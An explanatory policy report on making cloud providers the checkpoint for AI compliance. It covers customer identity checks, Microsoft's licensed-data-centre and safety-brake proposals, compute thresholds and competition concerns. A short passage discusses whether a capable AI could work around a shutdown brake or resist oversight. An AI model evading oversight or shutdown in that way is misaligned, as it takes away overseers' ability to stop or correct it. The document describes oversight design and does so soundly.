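# Cloud Providers' Platforms as the Basis for AI Compliance: Customer Checks, Licensing, Attestation and Market Power

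## Why AI rules reach for the cloud, and who runs it

Cloud computing means renting out processing power and storage over the internet. Cloud providers buy the chips, own the machines and run the data centres. AI developers mainly want compute from them, which is the processing power used to train AI models and run them for users. Since about 2023, researchers, officials and some providers have suggested that governments use these companies as a checkpoint. A provider would have to find out who is renting large amounts of compute, keep records of the use and, in some versions, refuse service to developers that break the rules. Legal duties like these, together with the means of showing that companies meet them, form a compliance regime.

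Only a handful of companies could run compliance checks for the largest AI models through their cloud platforms, and they have other interests in AI. They build models or own shares in the firms that do, sell security products, and advise governments on what the rules should be.

### How AI developers get their compute

Some developers belong to companies with their own data centres. Google DeepMind, which makes the Gemini models, uses Google's chips, and Meta's AI lab uses Meta's. OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, own very little of the hardware they use and rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks how much compute exists and who has it, estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100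 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million and Anthropic 1.2 million. The margins of error are wide, but on these figures two of the three biggest users rented nearly all their hardware.

AI developers rent computing power mostly from hyperscalers, the largest cloud providers, chiefly Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Smaller firms known as neoclouds, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, specialise in renting out AI chips. The distinction between providers and customers is becoming less clear. SpaceX, which trains its own models, now rents out spare capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI.

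The usual source for market shares is Synergy Research Group, a market research firm that measures what businesses spend on cloud infrastructure services. *Q2 Cloud Market Passes $143 Billion; Highest Growth Rate in Eight Years* (Synergy Research Group, 2026) defines these as basic computing and storage for rent (infrastructure as a service), ready-made environments for building software (platform as a service), and private clouds that a provider hosts for a single customer. Businesses spent $168 billion on these services in the third quarter of 2026, 55 per cent more than a year before, according to the firm's latest figures, reported in November in *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026).

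| Provider | Q3 2025 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 29% | 28% | 26% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 20% | 19% |
| Google | 13% | 15% | 16% |

The three together therefore have about 61 per cent of the market, nearly the same share as three years ago. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) puts their combined share at 61 per cent in the third quarter of 2023, 62 per cent a year later and 63 per cent a year after that. The market has grown to about two and a half times its size since 2023. Google's share has risen and Amazon's has fallen, so the three clearly compete with one another in some respects.

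These shares cover ordinary business computing as well as AI, and they exclude the chips Google uses for its own models, because no customer rents them. Ownership of AI chips is more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, though its data do not capture every chip. This figure is more useful to a regulator concerned with the training of the most powerful models. But it includes Meta, which keeps most of its compute for itself and would not be covered by a rule that applied only to companies with paying customers.

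### Why regulators start with compute

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms, skilled people and compute. Anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm at almost no cost, and a government has no way to count the copies. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute, by contrast, is a good place to apply rules because an authority can detect it, exclude someone from it and measure how much of it a developer has used, and because few firms supply it. Training a large model has also meant putting thousands of chips close together, in a building that is hard to hide.

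Compute is also expensive, so a regulator has few people to watch. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and almost $10 billion from July to September 2026 alone, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. A rule that applies only above a very high level of use exempts almost every cloud customer.

Governments can control the chips themselves, as the United States does through its export rules. The case for also working through the cloud is that it allows finer control. Once a chip has been exported, the government cannot recall it or control how its owner uses it. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, point out that a cloud provider can limit or end a customer's access at any moment, and already knows how much computing each customer uses because it bills by the chip-hour.

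A provider can convert chip-hours into a measure of training by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, the operations each can perform per second, and the fraction of that speed the customer's program reached. For example, ten thousand chips with a top speed of 10^15 operations per second, running for 100 days at 40 per cent of that speed, perform about 3.5 × 10^25 operations. The provider has all these figures on file except the 40 per cent, which it has to estimate.

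Heim and colleagues think a provider could probably tell whether a customer is training a large model or running one, and how much compute the job took. But it would have to look at the customer's code and data to learn what data went into the training or whether the developer ran a required safety test. A developer could also split its work among several providers so that no single one saw a large job. Heim and colleagues want providers to report in a standard form so that someone can add up the pieces. If a developer bought its own chips instead, they would count its internal use as if the company were its own customer.

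Airlines and banks already do similar things. Airlines check passengers' identities and turn some of them away, and banks keep records and report suspicious transfers. Banks are the closer model, though Heim and colleagues mention in passing that far fewer companies can supply compute for the most powerful models than can open a bank account. They count this as an advantage because a regulator has fewer firms to supervise, but it also leaves a customer who falls out with one of those firms with fewer alternatives.

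### Four jobs for a provider

Heim and colleagues divide the work that a provider could do for a regulator into four roles: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer.

A securer protects its customers' models from theft. Its main duty would be to guard the model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. A thief with enough chips needs only the weights to run the model. Protecting them would require locks, guards, firewalls and strict limits on which employees can reach which machines. The United States already requires similar precautions at data centres that hold health records or defence data. Heim and colleagues judged that providers' existing measures would probably stop an opportunist if the customer also took care, but not a determined and well-funded expert.

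As a record keeper, the provider would log how much compute each large customer used and link the log to a legal entity. If a model later caused harm, investigators could trace it to whoever had trained it. This role is the easiest to carry out because providers already collect most of the information for their own purposes.

A cloud provider acting as a verifier has to check what its customers say. Suppose the law requires developers to report any training run above a certain size, and a customer that rented an enormous amount of computing power says it trained only several small models. The provider would compare that explanation with its usage data and tell the regulator if the two did not match.

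A cloud provider could use the information it has to enforce rules. For example, it might refuse to supply compute for a very large training run until the developer proved that it had notified the government. Providers already close customers' accounts, which is simple, but switching off one particular model is much harder because the provider would have to see inside the customer's work to find it.

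The roles differ in how much they leave to the judgement of a private company. A provider that keeps logs stores them until an official with legal authority asks for them. A provider that decides whether a customer's explanation is good enough, or whether to slow the customer's work while it investigates, has discretion over that customer's business. Heim and colleagues go further and suggest that providers write safety conditions into their own terms of service and enforce those too. This would not require a regulator, and a customer who thought the provider was wrong would have a contract dispute with it.

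Their main example was Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, under which the Commerce Department proposed requiring providers to identify their foreign customers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the division into four roles does not depend on it.

### The main terms

A know-your-customer (KYC) check requires a company to establish who a customer is, assess the risk that the customer poses and watch for suspicious use. Banks developed the practice. Business normally goes ahead unless the check reveals a problem.

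Under licensing, nobody may carry on an activity until a regulator has approved it. The licence can cover a developer, a model or a building. A licensed AI data centre, an idea Microsoft proposed in 2023, is one that a regulator has approved for training or running powerful models.

Attestation is a signed statement from hardware about which software it is running. The chip computes a short fingerprint of the software and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. A remote party can then check the signature and compare the fingerprint with a list of known good values. From here on, "verifier" means only the party that does this check. Attestation usually comes with confidential computing, in which a program runs inside protected memory that even the machine's operator should not be able to read. Heim and colleagues hoped that the combination would one day let a developer prove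 what data it had trained on without handing the data over.

A customer is locked in when changing supplier is difficult enough to keep it where it is. The obstacle may be a fee for moving data, months of engineers' time, or a new round of approvals. A firm has market power when it can keep its prices above the competitive level, or its quality below it, without losing the business. Lock-in is one source of market power, though a firm with locked-in customers may still have to compete for every new one. A large market share does not prove market power by itself. Competition authorities in the United States and Britain were already looking into the cloud and its ties to AI developers when Heim and colleagues wrote.

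### Landlord, investor, rival and adviser

Amazon's dealings with Anthropic show how these positions overlap. In April 2026 Anthropic committed more than $100 billion over ten years for up to 5 gigawatts of Amazon's computing capacity, while Amazon agreed to invest $5 billion in Anthropic immediately and up to $20 billion later, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon booked $16.8 billion in pre-tax gains in the first quarter of that year on the Anthropic stake it already held. If cloud providers had to check their customers, Amazon would be vetting a company that pays it for computing and whose success raises its own profits.

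Google rents chips to AI developers that it also competes with directly. According to Epoch AI, it divides its chips among Google DeepMind, other internal uses and outside cloud customers. Anthropic is one of those customers. If Google had to keep detailed records of large training runs, some of those records would concern a competitor to Gemini.

Microsoft, too, rents compute to Anthropic, and it is the clearest case of a provider helping to shape the rules. Egan and Heim cite its president, Brad Smith, among those who had already called for checks modelled on KYC. They recommend that the US government design the scheme with the providers, which would give the industry a standing role in the work. The providers have knowledge that officials lack about how a data centre's billing and monitoring systems work, so there is good reason to involve them. But the companies under the duty would then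 help decide what counts as meeting it.

Cloud providers also have a commercial interest in these rules. Heim and colleagues observed in 2024 that many providers, especially the larger ones, offered customers security software for managing access and encrypting data, often free or as a standard part of the service. If a regulator accepted the output of these tools as evidence of compliance, customers would need software that is now optional.

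These facts describe providers' incentives but do not show that any provider has favoured a company it owns shares in, spied on a rival or proposed a rule to hurt one. A company can recommend a sensible rule that also benefits it.

The largest customers can also avoid depending on one cloud provider for everything, unlike a smaller developer with a single provider. Anthropic's share-sale filing disclosed at least $475 billion in future cloud purchases, much of which it must pay for regardless of how much it uses (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). At least $389.9 billion of that is for purchases from Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), SpaceXAI and Microsoft. Contracts on that scale make it very costly for Anthropic to leave the cloud, but it has spread them over several suppliers.

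In a footnote, Heim and colleagues expected their proposals to have a limited effect on competition, because the duties would fall only on providers big enough to host the largest AI projects and on customers whose jobs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. This is a fair answer to the worry that paperwork will overwhelm small firms, but it doesn't address the effect on the customers who are covered. Few suppliers can offer as much compute as these customers need, and a compliance regime could leave them with even fewer.

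Using a provider as a checkpoint can also make that provider hard to replace, depending largely on whether a customer's approvals and compliance records remain valid when it leaves. If every provider keeps the same records in the same format, and a regulator accepts a check by one as valid for all, a developer can move its work and lose little. If the approval applies only to one company's data centre, or the proof of compliance comes from software that only that company runs, the developer has to start the process again elsewhere and may have to stop training while it does.

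## Microsoft's proposal for licensed AI data centres

In May 2023 Microsoft proposed that the most powerful AI models should run only in data centres that a regulator had approved. The proposal appears in *Governing AI* (2023), a policy paper by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith. A week earlier Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had asked Congress to set up licensing for such models. Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI and ran its GPT-4 model on the Azure cloud, endorsed the request and proposed that the data centres' operators be licensed too.

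Microsoft called these "early ideas" and gave little detail on some of the points that would determine who benefits. They are still worth reading closely because Microsoft would have been one of the first companies to need the licence.

### Separate rules for applications, models and data centres

Different companies often control different parts of an AI product. A software firm may sell an application that relies on OpenAI's model, and OpenAI may run that model in Microsoft's data centres. Microsoft wanted the law to give each company duties that match the part it controls.

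Microsoft thought existing law was mostly sufficient for AI applications. For example, a bank may not discriminate by race or gender when it grants mortgages, whether a clerk or an AI system makes the decision. Agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration would need staff who understand AI, but in many areas they could keep enforcing existing laws.

Microsoft proposed requiring a licence from a new agency for a small group of "highly capable" models. It suggested that governments first identify these models by the amount of compute used in training. It expected this measure to become less reliable as better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute, so the agency would later test what a model can do instead. To get a licence, a developer might have to notify the agency before a large training run, look for dangerous capabilities, let outside experts test the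 model before release and monitor it afterwards. The agency would then license the model for permitted uses in a licensed data centre.

The data-centre operator would need a licence of its own. It would have to show the regulator that it had technical capabilities in cybersecurity, physical security and "safety architecture", and possibly that it complied with export controls. Microsoft does not define safety architecture, but the term seems to cover at least the means to intervene when an AI system controls something like a power grid.

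A licensed operator would also have continuing duties to exchange information about threats with the developer and the regulator, and to help enforce export controls. It could help the regulator confirm that customers had the right licences for their models. Microsoft also suggested that any use of compute that looked like a large training run be reported, so that the regulator could investigate. The closest precedent it offered was the licensing of telecommunications networks.

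The licensing passages do not specify a minimum size for a data centre, a required level of security, a procedure for appeals or what would happen to the models in a data centre that lost its licence. They are also inconsistent about whether the licence covers training. The text applies it to data centres used for "testing or deployment" of powerful models, while the summary chart has a licence for "training and deployment". This affects how many companies could qualify because, as Microsoft points out, running a finished model does not take the highly specialised infrastructure needed to build one.

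### Know your cloud, your customer and your content

Microsoft borrowed the know-your-customer check from banking and turned it into three duties, which it called KY3C.

| Duty | Who would owe it | What the company would do | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know your cloud | Developers of designated powerful models | Use licensed data centres | The regulator |
| Know your customer | The company that deals directly with the customer: developer, application provider or cloud operator | Establish who is using the model, at least for sensitive uses | The regulator |
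| Know your content | Companies whose AI systems produce images, video or audio | Label the material as AI-made | The public |

Microsoft says the labels are meant to benefit the public. It is less explicit about whom the other duties are owed to, but companies would presumably answer to the regulator, since it would issue the licences.

"Know your cloud" would require an AI developer to confirm that its supplier's data centre had a licence. This reverses the arrangement in banking, where the supplier checks the customer. It matters more for competition than any other part of KY3C because it would stop developers from buying compute from an unlicensed provider at any price.

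Under Microsoft's "know your customer" proposal, the cloud operator would have to know who was accessing a model for some sensitive uses, even if that was someone other than the developer renting the machines. If Anthropic ran a model in Microsoft's data centre and sold access to a chemical company, for example, the duty could require Microsoft, which sells AI services of its own, to find out about Anthropic's customer. Microsoft left open who should collect and keep such data. A rule could let the developer do the check and give the operator only a confirmation, so the operator would learn much less about a rival's business.

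Labelling has little to do with data centres. Microsoft included it mainly to counter deepfakes.

### A backup brake in the data centre

The licence would also have applied to AI systems that control critical infrastructure, such as electricity grids, water supplies and city traffic. For these systems, Microsoft wanted the law to require "safety brakes" that let people slow or stop them. It compared these to the emergency brake on a lift, which catches the car if the cable breaks.

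The government would first decide which systems need a brake. Microsoft suggested starting with those that affect large networks, handle physical inputs and outputs, run at least partly on their own and could cause large-scale harm. A chatbot that answers a power company's customers would not count. The developer would have to build the brake into the system, and whoever used the system would have to test it regularly.

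If a utility's own controls failed, the data-centre operator would provide what Microsoft called a "second and separate layer of protection". For a power grid, the company running the servers might be able to disconnect the AI system when the utility could not.

This is a sensible engineering principle, but the paper does not explain how the operator would know that the utility's controls had failed, or who would give the order. As Heim and colleagues pointed out, switching off one model is much harder than closing an account. Cutting off a system that balances a grid could also do damage unless the utility had another way to keep the grid running. The operator, the utility and the regulator would need to agree on all this beforehand, and Microsoft expected them to coordinate closely.

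Microsoft itself raised a harder objection, that a sufficiently capable AI system might work around the brake. It answered that outside experts had tested GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and found that neither could evade human oversight or resist being shut down. Those tests covered the models of early 2023, so they don't answer the objection for later ones. Smith's view had changed by December 2026, when he warned that AI was "slipping beyond our control", according to ABC News' *Microsoft president warns AI is 'slipping beyond our control'* (2026).

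### Who could get a licence, and who would write the rules

Microsoft anticipated the suspicion that the plan would favour companies like itself. It wrote that a licensed facility for critical infrastructure would not have to belong to a hyperscaler, because a utility could build and license its own. Developers of powerful models would have "several vendors from which to choose" and could also build or operate their own licensed facilities.

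Licensing cannot by itself ensure that there are several vendors, since that depends on how many companies apply and pass, which Microsoft did not estimate. Having several vendors at the top of the market is still plausible, because the companies that already rent compute to OpenAI and Anthropic would all have a strong reason to apply. A smaller cloud company would have to decide whether the extra business justified the cost of guards, security staff and inspections. That would depend on the standard, which Microsoft did not specify. Heim and colleagues' doubts about providers' existing defences suggest that even the hyperscalers would have had to improve theirs to meet a strict standard.

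Under Microsoft's proposal, a company could license its own facility, but owning one is expensive. Microsoft's example of an advanced AI data centre was the one it built for OpenAI in Iowa. It had more than 10,000 high-end graphics chips and ranked among the world's five most powerful supercomputers when it opened in 2020. OpenAI now uses far more computing power and rents nearly all of it, so owning everything is mostly a theoretical option for a company in its position. Google and Meta could have licensed their own facilities at once because they already had data centres and chips. A large utility might also be able to use its own facility, since it would only need to run a model, but a small town's water company would probably rent.

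Microsoft wanted the backup brake to be separate from the utility's first set of controls, but a utility that built its own data centre would hold both. The separation would then have to come from how the systems were engineered. If a regulator decided that only a different company could provide it, the utility could not self-host and would have to use a cloud provider.

Microsoft also promised to share its specialist knowledge to help governments decide which models needed a licence, and to support them in defining what a developer must show and in enforcing the rules, including the licensing of data centres. It said that "other leading AI developers" would need to share their knowledge too. Officials would have needed the help, since few people outside these companies had built such models or the machines to train them. But the companies advising them would also have been applying for licences,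 and the plan gives no specific role to smaller providers or to the customers who would have to buy from licence-holders.

The paper also promotes Azure in places. Microsoft says that customers who use GPT-4 through Azure benefit from its "trust and compliance commitments" and from the safety systems it has built around the model. A regulator who modelled the licence on Azure's existing practices would therefore have given Microsoft a head start. Nothing in the plan guards against that, although this does not show that Microsoft designed the licence to exclude anyone.

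### The Senate hearing

On 12 September 2023 Smith took the idea to a Senate subcommittee. Its leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, had just published a framework for AI legislation that included licences and an independent oversight body. In his written testimony, *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*, Smith (2023) supported the framework and also asked for licensed data centres.

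Smith kept most of the May plan, including KY3C and the backup brake. He put "know your cloud" more bluntly than before, saying that developers of highly capable models "would have to use licensed AI cloud infrastructure". The licence conditions changed a little. Customer checks, previously a continuing duty, became a condition of the licence, as did the ability to apply a safety brake. Compliance with export controls was no longer a condition, although Smith still argued for a new generation of export controls alongside the licence.

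The testimony omits the May paper's assurances about competition, namely that developers could choose among several vendors or license their own facility, and that the operator need not be a hyperscaler. A footnote refers readers to that paper for details, so Smith had not withdrawn the assurances. But a senator who read only the testimony would have learned that developers must use licensed clouds, and not that they could build their own.

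In the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript *Oversight of A.I* (2025), Smith tells Senator Jon Ossoff that a licence should not be so hard to get that only a few big companies can obtain one. He is talking about licences for models, but the same reasoning applies to data centres. He also says that the requirement should mostly be a licence to deploy a model, with a possible duty to tell an independent authority when a training run begins and ends. He compares this with aviation, where Boeing may build a plane but the Federal Aviation Administration has to certify it before an airline can fly it.

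Earlier in the same exchange he had described how Microsoft was trying to build safety controls into its data centres so that open-source models, which anyone can download, could run there without causing harm. This could be very useful for a customer with a modest budget. But if the safeguards that satisfied the regulator belonged to Microsoft's data centre and not to the model, the customer could move the model elsewhere in an afternoon but would have to find or build new safeguards before using it.

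Smith also suggested using licensed data centres abroad. If the US government had doubts about a country, it might let Nvidia send chips there only for a trusted company's licensed data centre, with customer checks and limits on what the model could do. The licence would then help determine which companies could operate in that country, as well as which were safe.

William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, was less convinced. He told the same hearing that no company or country controlled a chokepoint in AI, and that most models would fit on a large USB drive. He thought governments could regulate how people used a model far more easily than how they created it. Microsoft had conceded part of this in May, when it wrote that moving a model's weights across borders was "currently trivial". The protection a licensed data centre gives to the weights it holds does not extend to copies that have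 already left it.

Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, called audits and certifications necessary "half measures" that companies tend to reduce to box-checking. He wanted firm prohibitions and legal liability for harm. A data-centre licence would have force if a regulator inspected the building and could close it, but Hartzog's complaint would apply if the operator only filed an annual form about its own security.

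### Versions for other governments

Microsoft also adapted the paper for other countries. Its 2023 edition of *Governing AI* for Japan repeats the licensing plan almost word for word, including the assurances about vendors, hyperscalers and self-built facilities. The 2023 edition for India also keeps the licence conditions, the reference to "several vendors" and the option for developers to run their own cloud.

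In both, Microsoft also proposed that countries recognise one another's safety certificates for AI systems, as they do for aircraft, which can fly from Tokyo or Delhi to New York without being refitted. This would save developers from repeating the same tests in every country. It would not necessarily help a developer switch cloud providers within a country, since Microsoft did not propose that an approval obtained in one licensed data centre should carry over to another.

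The British edition of Microsoft's *Governing AI* is shorter and softer. It keeps the licensed data centre, the backup layer of protection and KY3C, but its governance chapter leaves out the assurances about competition. It also differs in proposing that G7 countries first agree a voluntary code covering licensing for powerful models and obligations for infrastructure operators, then write these into national law. Microsoft presented the code as something governments could do before formal regulation was in place.

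### Where Google and Amazon stood

Microsoft's May paper quotes one recommendation from a white paper Google had published a week earlier, which urged governments to "direct sectoral regulators to update existing oversight and enforcement regimes" to cover AI. Microsoft agreed, and the advice matches its own plan for applications. But Microsoft also wanted a new agency with the power to license models and data centres. The quotation does not show whether Google would have opposed such a licence.

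In July 2023, Amazon, Google and Microsoft made voluntary commitments to the White House to test their most advanced models, invest in security and help people recognise AI-made material. The commitments did not include licensing, and Smith told the Senate that law would have to build on them. A company could sign them because it wanted legislation or because it hoped to avoid it, so Amazon's signature is weak evidence of its view of licensing. The licensed data centre is best treated as Microsoft's proposal rather than the common position of the large cloud providers.

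### What became of the idea

The United States has not adopted data-centre licensing for AI safety. The European Union's AI Act does not require it either, and puts its duties mainly on those who develop, sell and use AI. It is harder to be certain about other countries, because governments also license data centres for unrelated reasons, such as telecommunications, and could attach AI conditions to those licences.

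President Trump's administration chose a lighter approach, at least on paper. Nolan (2026), in *Microsoft's Brad Smith on Washington's AI policy*, reported that a June 2026 executive order created a voluntary process for reviewing new models before release and explicitly avoided a formal licensing system. The same month, the Commerce Department used export-control law to make Anthropic withdraw two models, and officials later pressed OpenAI to limit the release of a model. Critics said this amounted to a licensing regime without legislation or published criteria.

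Smith made a similar complaint in July, telling Nolan that the country had "regulation without transparent or complete rules" and that businesses could not plan under it. He objected that export control was the only tool officials had when they decided to act against Anthropic's model. He did not object to the decision itself, since they believed there was an urgent cybersecurity risk.

Under Microsoft's 2023 plan, an agency that licensed both models and data centres could have suspended a model's licence under published rules and told data centre operators to stop running it. If the model were Anthropic's, the order would have gone to companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which supply Anthropic's computing and have their own interests in how well Anthropic does. Their position would still have been awkward, though clearer rules would have made it easier to scrutinise.

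By October Smith was asking for global rules, with Britain in the lead, according to *Microsoft's Brad Smith says AI needs global safety rules, led by UK* (Constantin, 2026). He wanted companies to report incidents and developers to have an emergency brake (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft president says AI faces fewer safety rules than milk*). He also asked for independent, government-led evaluation before release, according to *AI Needs Safety Laws Like Washing Machines, Brad Smith* (Mills, 2026). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also called for a brake (Leong, 2026, *Microsoft Pres Says Milk Is More Regulated Than AI*).

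Parts of the 2023 plan reappear here. That plan made evaluation before release a condition of the model licence and included a brake for AI that ran critical infrastructure. Mills describes a broader brake that could shut down rogue systems generally. None of the three October requests is for a data-centre licence.

In December Smith asked Congress to pass a comprehensive AI safety law in the first half of 2027. Microsoft proposed five measures, including legal limits on developing and using the most dangerous AI capabilities, according to Sina's Chinese news report *微软呼吁美国国会2027年上半年通过全面AI安全立法 建议对最危险AI能力的开发和使用设定法律限制* (2026). Congress could enforce such limits with or without licensed data centres. The customer check in the 2023 plan had come closer than licensing to becoming American law, as the Commerce Department turned it into a proposed rule for cloud providers in 2024.

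## Customer identity checks by cloud providers

Microsoft said little in 2023 about how a cloud provider would check its customers. Egan and Heim worked out a procedure the same year, borrowing most of it from banking. It covers far fewer customers than the rule the Commerce Department later proposed, and many objections to that rule do not apply to their procedure.

### The check, step by step

The scheme applies only to customers who use, or plan to use, more than a set amount of compute. Egan and Heim suggested starting at roughly the amount needed to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million. They expected this threshold to cover only a handful of customers, all of whom could afford the administrative costs.

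The provider would first establish who the customer is. It would ask for the company's name, proof of incorporation, registered address and tax number, and for the names of its directors, senior managers and beneficial owners. Banks use the term "beneficial owner" for anyone who has substantial control over a company or owns at least 25 per cent of it. The provider would record each beneficial owner's nationality, date of birth, home address and government identity number, and compare the answers with official registers.

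Most companies have this information ready because their banks also ask for it. In November 2026, however, the US Treasury's financial crimes office proposed three changes to the rules for how banks collect information about the owners of business accounts, including how often they must ask for it, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026).

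Next, the provider would ask in general terms what the compute is for, and whether the customer will rent any of it to someone else. It would then monitor the customer's usage. A customer may sign up for a small job and keep adding chips, so Egan and Heim want warnings at levels such as 50 and 80 per cent of the threshold. If a customer reached the threshold without passing the check, the provider would end the customer's access.

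The provider would also compare the customer with a government list of warning signs. Some signs are easy to check, such as whether the customer is on a sanctions list or on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain American technology. Others take judgement, such as an unclear source of funds or a director who works with a research institute in a country of concern. A request for far more compute than today's leading models need would also count. This sign would flag any developer about to overtake its rivals, partly to give the government early warning of sudden advances.

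If a customer matched the high-risk profile, the provider would report it to a new unit in the Commerce Department. The government would make most decisions about whom to refuse. Egan and Heim wanted the government to prohibit providers from supplying above-threshold compute to organisations on the Entity List without a licence, and to be able to order a provider to pause or stop serving anyone who broke the rules. The provider would have less discretion than if it wrote safety conditions into its own contracts, but it would still decide whether to report a doubtful customer.

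Banking's history also shows why enforcement matters. For more than a decade after 1972, American regulators did not enforce banks' duty to report, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Egan and Heim therefore recommend real fines and suggest rewards for whistleblowers.

### A threshold in chip-hours

Suppose the threshold is 10^26 operations, the figure in President Biden's 2023 order on AI. An Nvidia H100 chip can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the precision developers commonly use for training. At 40 per cent of that peak, it performs 4 × 10^14. The time needed is therefore:

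10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 69 million chip-hours.

A developer could finish this in 100 days with about 29,000 chips. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, the bill would be nearly $140 million. If the provider checked the customer's running total, it would see the following:

| Share of threshold | Operations | Chip-hours | Day reached with 29,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
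| 50% | 5 × 10^25 | 35 million | 50 |
| 80% | 8 × 10^25 | 56 million | 80 |
| 100% | 10^26 | 69 million | 100 |

The second warning would leave the provider 20 days to complete its checks. It would usually have much longer, because a customer renting 29,000 chips would normally talk to the sales department first. Egan and Heim also expected few borderline cases, since most customers use either a tiny fraction of the threshold or far more than it.

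The 40 per cent figure is an estimate, however. If the customer's program reached 30 per cent of the chips' peak speed, the same 69 million chip-hours would amount to 7.5 × 10^25 operations, well under the threshold. A regulator could avoid disputes over the percentage by assuming that every chip ran at full speed, but the check would then start at 28 million chip-hours and include customers who never came close to 10^26 operations.

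Chip-hours also include experiments and failed attempts. Egan and Heim note that a project's total compute can be two to four times what the final training run takes. A customer whose account showed 10^26 operations might have used only a quarter to a half of them for the final training run.

The threshold would also need regular revision. The whole run would take less than two days on the 1.7 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Under the proposal, the government would review the figure with industry. Better algorithms might justify a lower threshold because developers could build the same model with less compute, while better defences against misuse might justify a higher one.

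### What the provider can see

A provider knows who pays for an account and which internet addresses the customer connects from. It also knows how many chips the customer rented, what type they are, how they are linked and how long they ran. Because it runs the data center, it can measure the power the machines draw and the traffic between them. Thousands of chips joined by very fast connections suggest that the customer is training an AI model, but don't prove it.

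A cloud provider does not normally know what a customer's model is learning. Cloud contracts promise customers confidentiality, and some providers sell confidential computing, which prevents even their own staff from seeing the customer's data. A drug company and a weapons programme could rent the same machines for the same number of hours. The provider can ask each what it is doing and check whether the pattern of use fits the answer, but it would struggle to detect a careful lie.

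Egan and Heim accept this limit because they think stronger inspection would drive customers away and expose valuable secrets. They suggest research into traffic patterns that might distinguish training a model from running it, and into a "proof of training" that would let a customer show what it did without handing over its data.

That distinction matters because their scheme covers only development. A popular chatbot can use as many chip-hours answering questions as another company's model uses in training. If the provider cannot tell training from answering questions, it will have to check both customers or accept each one's word. The scheme also deliberately excludes small specialised models, some of which raise concerns about biological or chemical weapons even though they need little compute.

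### One customer with several providers

AI developers could try to stay under the threshold by splitting their computing among several cloud providers. If a developer divided the 69 million chip-hours equally among three providers, each would see 23 million, a third of the threshold and too little to trigger the 50 per cent warning. Some bank customers did something similar when they learned that American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day. They split their deposits, a practice called structuring, which the United States later made a crime.

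Splitting work across several accounts would be inconvenient for a single training run, which works best on one large group of closely connected chips, but easier for a project with several separate stages. A provider could watch for one customer using several accounts on its own cloud, but it could not see that customer's accounts with other providers.

Egan and Heim propose that providers share information to catch such cases, but the providers are also competitors, and American antitrust law may restrict what they can tell one another. If Amazon learned how much compute Google was selling to each large AI developer, it could use that when setting its own prices. Egan and Heim want the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to publish guidance on what providers may share. The two agencies had already said that a well-designed exchange of information about cyber threats was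 unlikely to cause antitrust problems.

Providers could use a cryptographic method called private set intersection, which lets two companies find out which customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. A shared registry run by the regulator would be simpler. Each provider would report how much it had sold to each large customer, and the regulator would add up the amounts without telling any provider what the others had sold. The registry could also record that a customer had passed its identity check, so that a second provider would not have to repeat it.

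A registry can combine accounts only if its records show that they belong to the same customer. A developer that rented through three shell companies would appear as three customers unless the providers had found the common owner. Egan and Heim suggest that government investigators could make their own spot checks, which is realistic when only a few companies in the world need this much compute.

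### The Commerce Department's proposal

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed its own rules for customer checks in *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The proposal came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which also runs export controls, and combined two presidential orders. In January 2021 President Trump had ordered checks to stop foreign hackers from hiding behind rented American servers. President Biden's 2023 order extended the requirements to foreign resellers and the training of large AI models.

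| | Egan and Heim's scheme | Commerce's proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Powerful AI models and foreign military use | Foreign hackers and AI that could help them |
| Customers to verify | Those above a compute threshold | All foreign customers, however small |
| AI threshold | About the level of GPT-4 at first | The department would set it later |
| Reports to government | Customers with a high-risk profile | Foreign customers' training of certain large models |

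Each American provider would have needed a written customer identification programme. The provider would first have had to work out whether a customer and its beneficial owners were American. If any were foreign, it would have had to collect their names, addresses, payment details, email addresses, telephone numbers and IP addresses, and verify their identities before opening the account. The department left out national identity numbers, which Egan and Heim had wanted, because it judged that verifying them would be too burdensome.

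Providers could choose their own methods as long as they formed a "reasonable belief" about each foreign customer's identity. They would have to decide in advance when to refuse, restrict or close an account, and how to help a legitimate customer who failed the check. They would also have to keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it, and certify to the department every year that their programme was up to date.

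The department defined cloud infrastructure very broadly, to include free trials and content delivery networks, which store copies of websites close to their users. Providers would have had the same duty for a foreign student trying out a small server as for a foreign laboratory renting thousands of chips.

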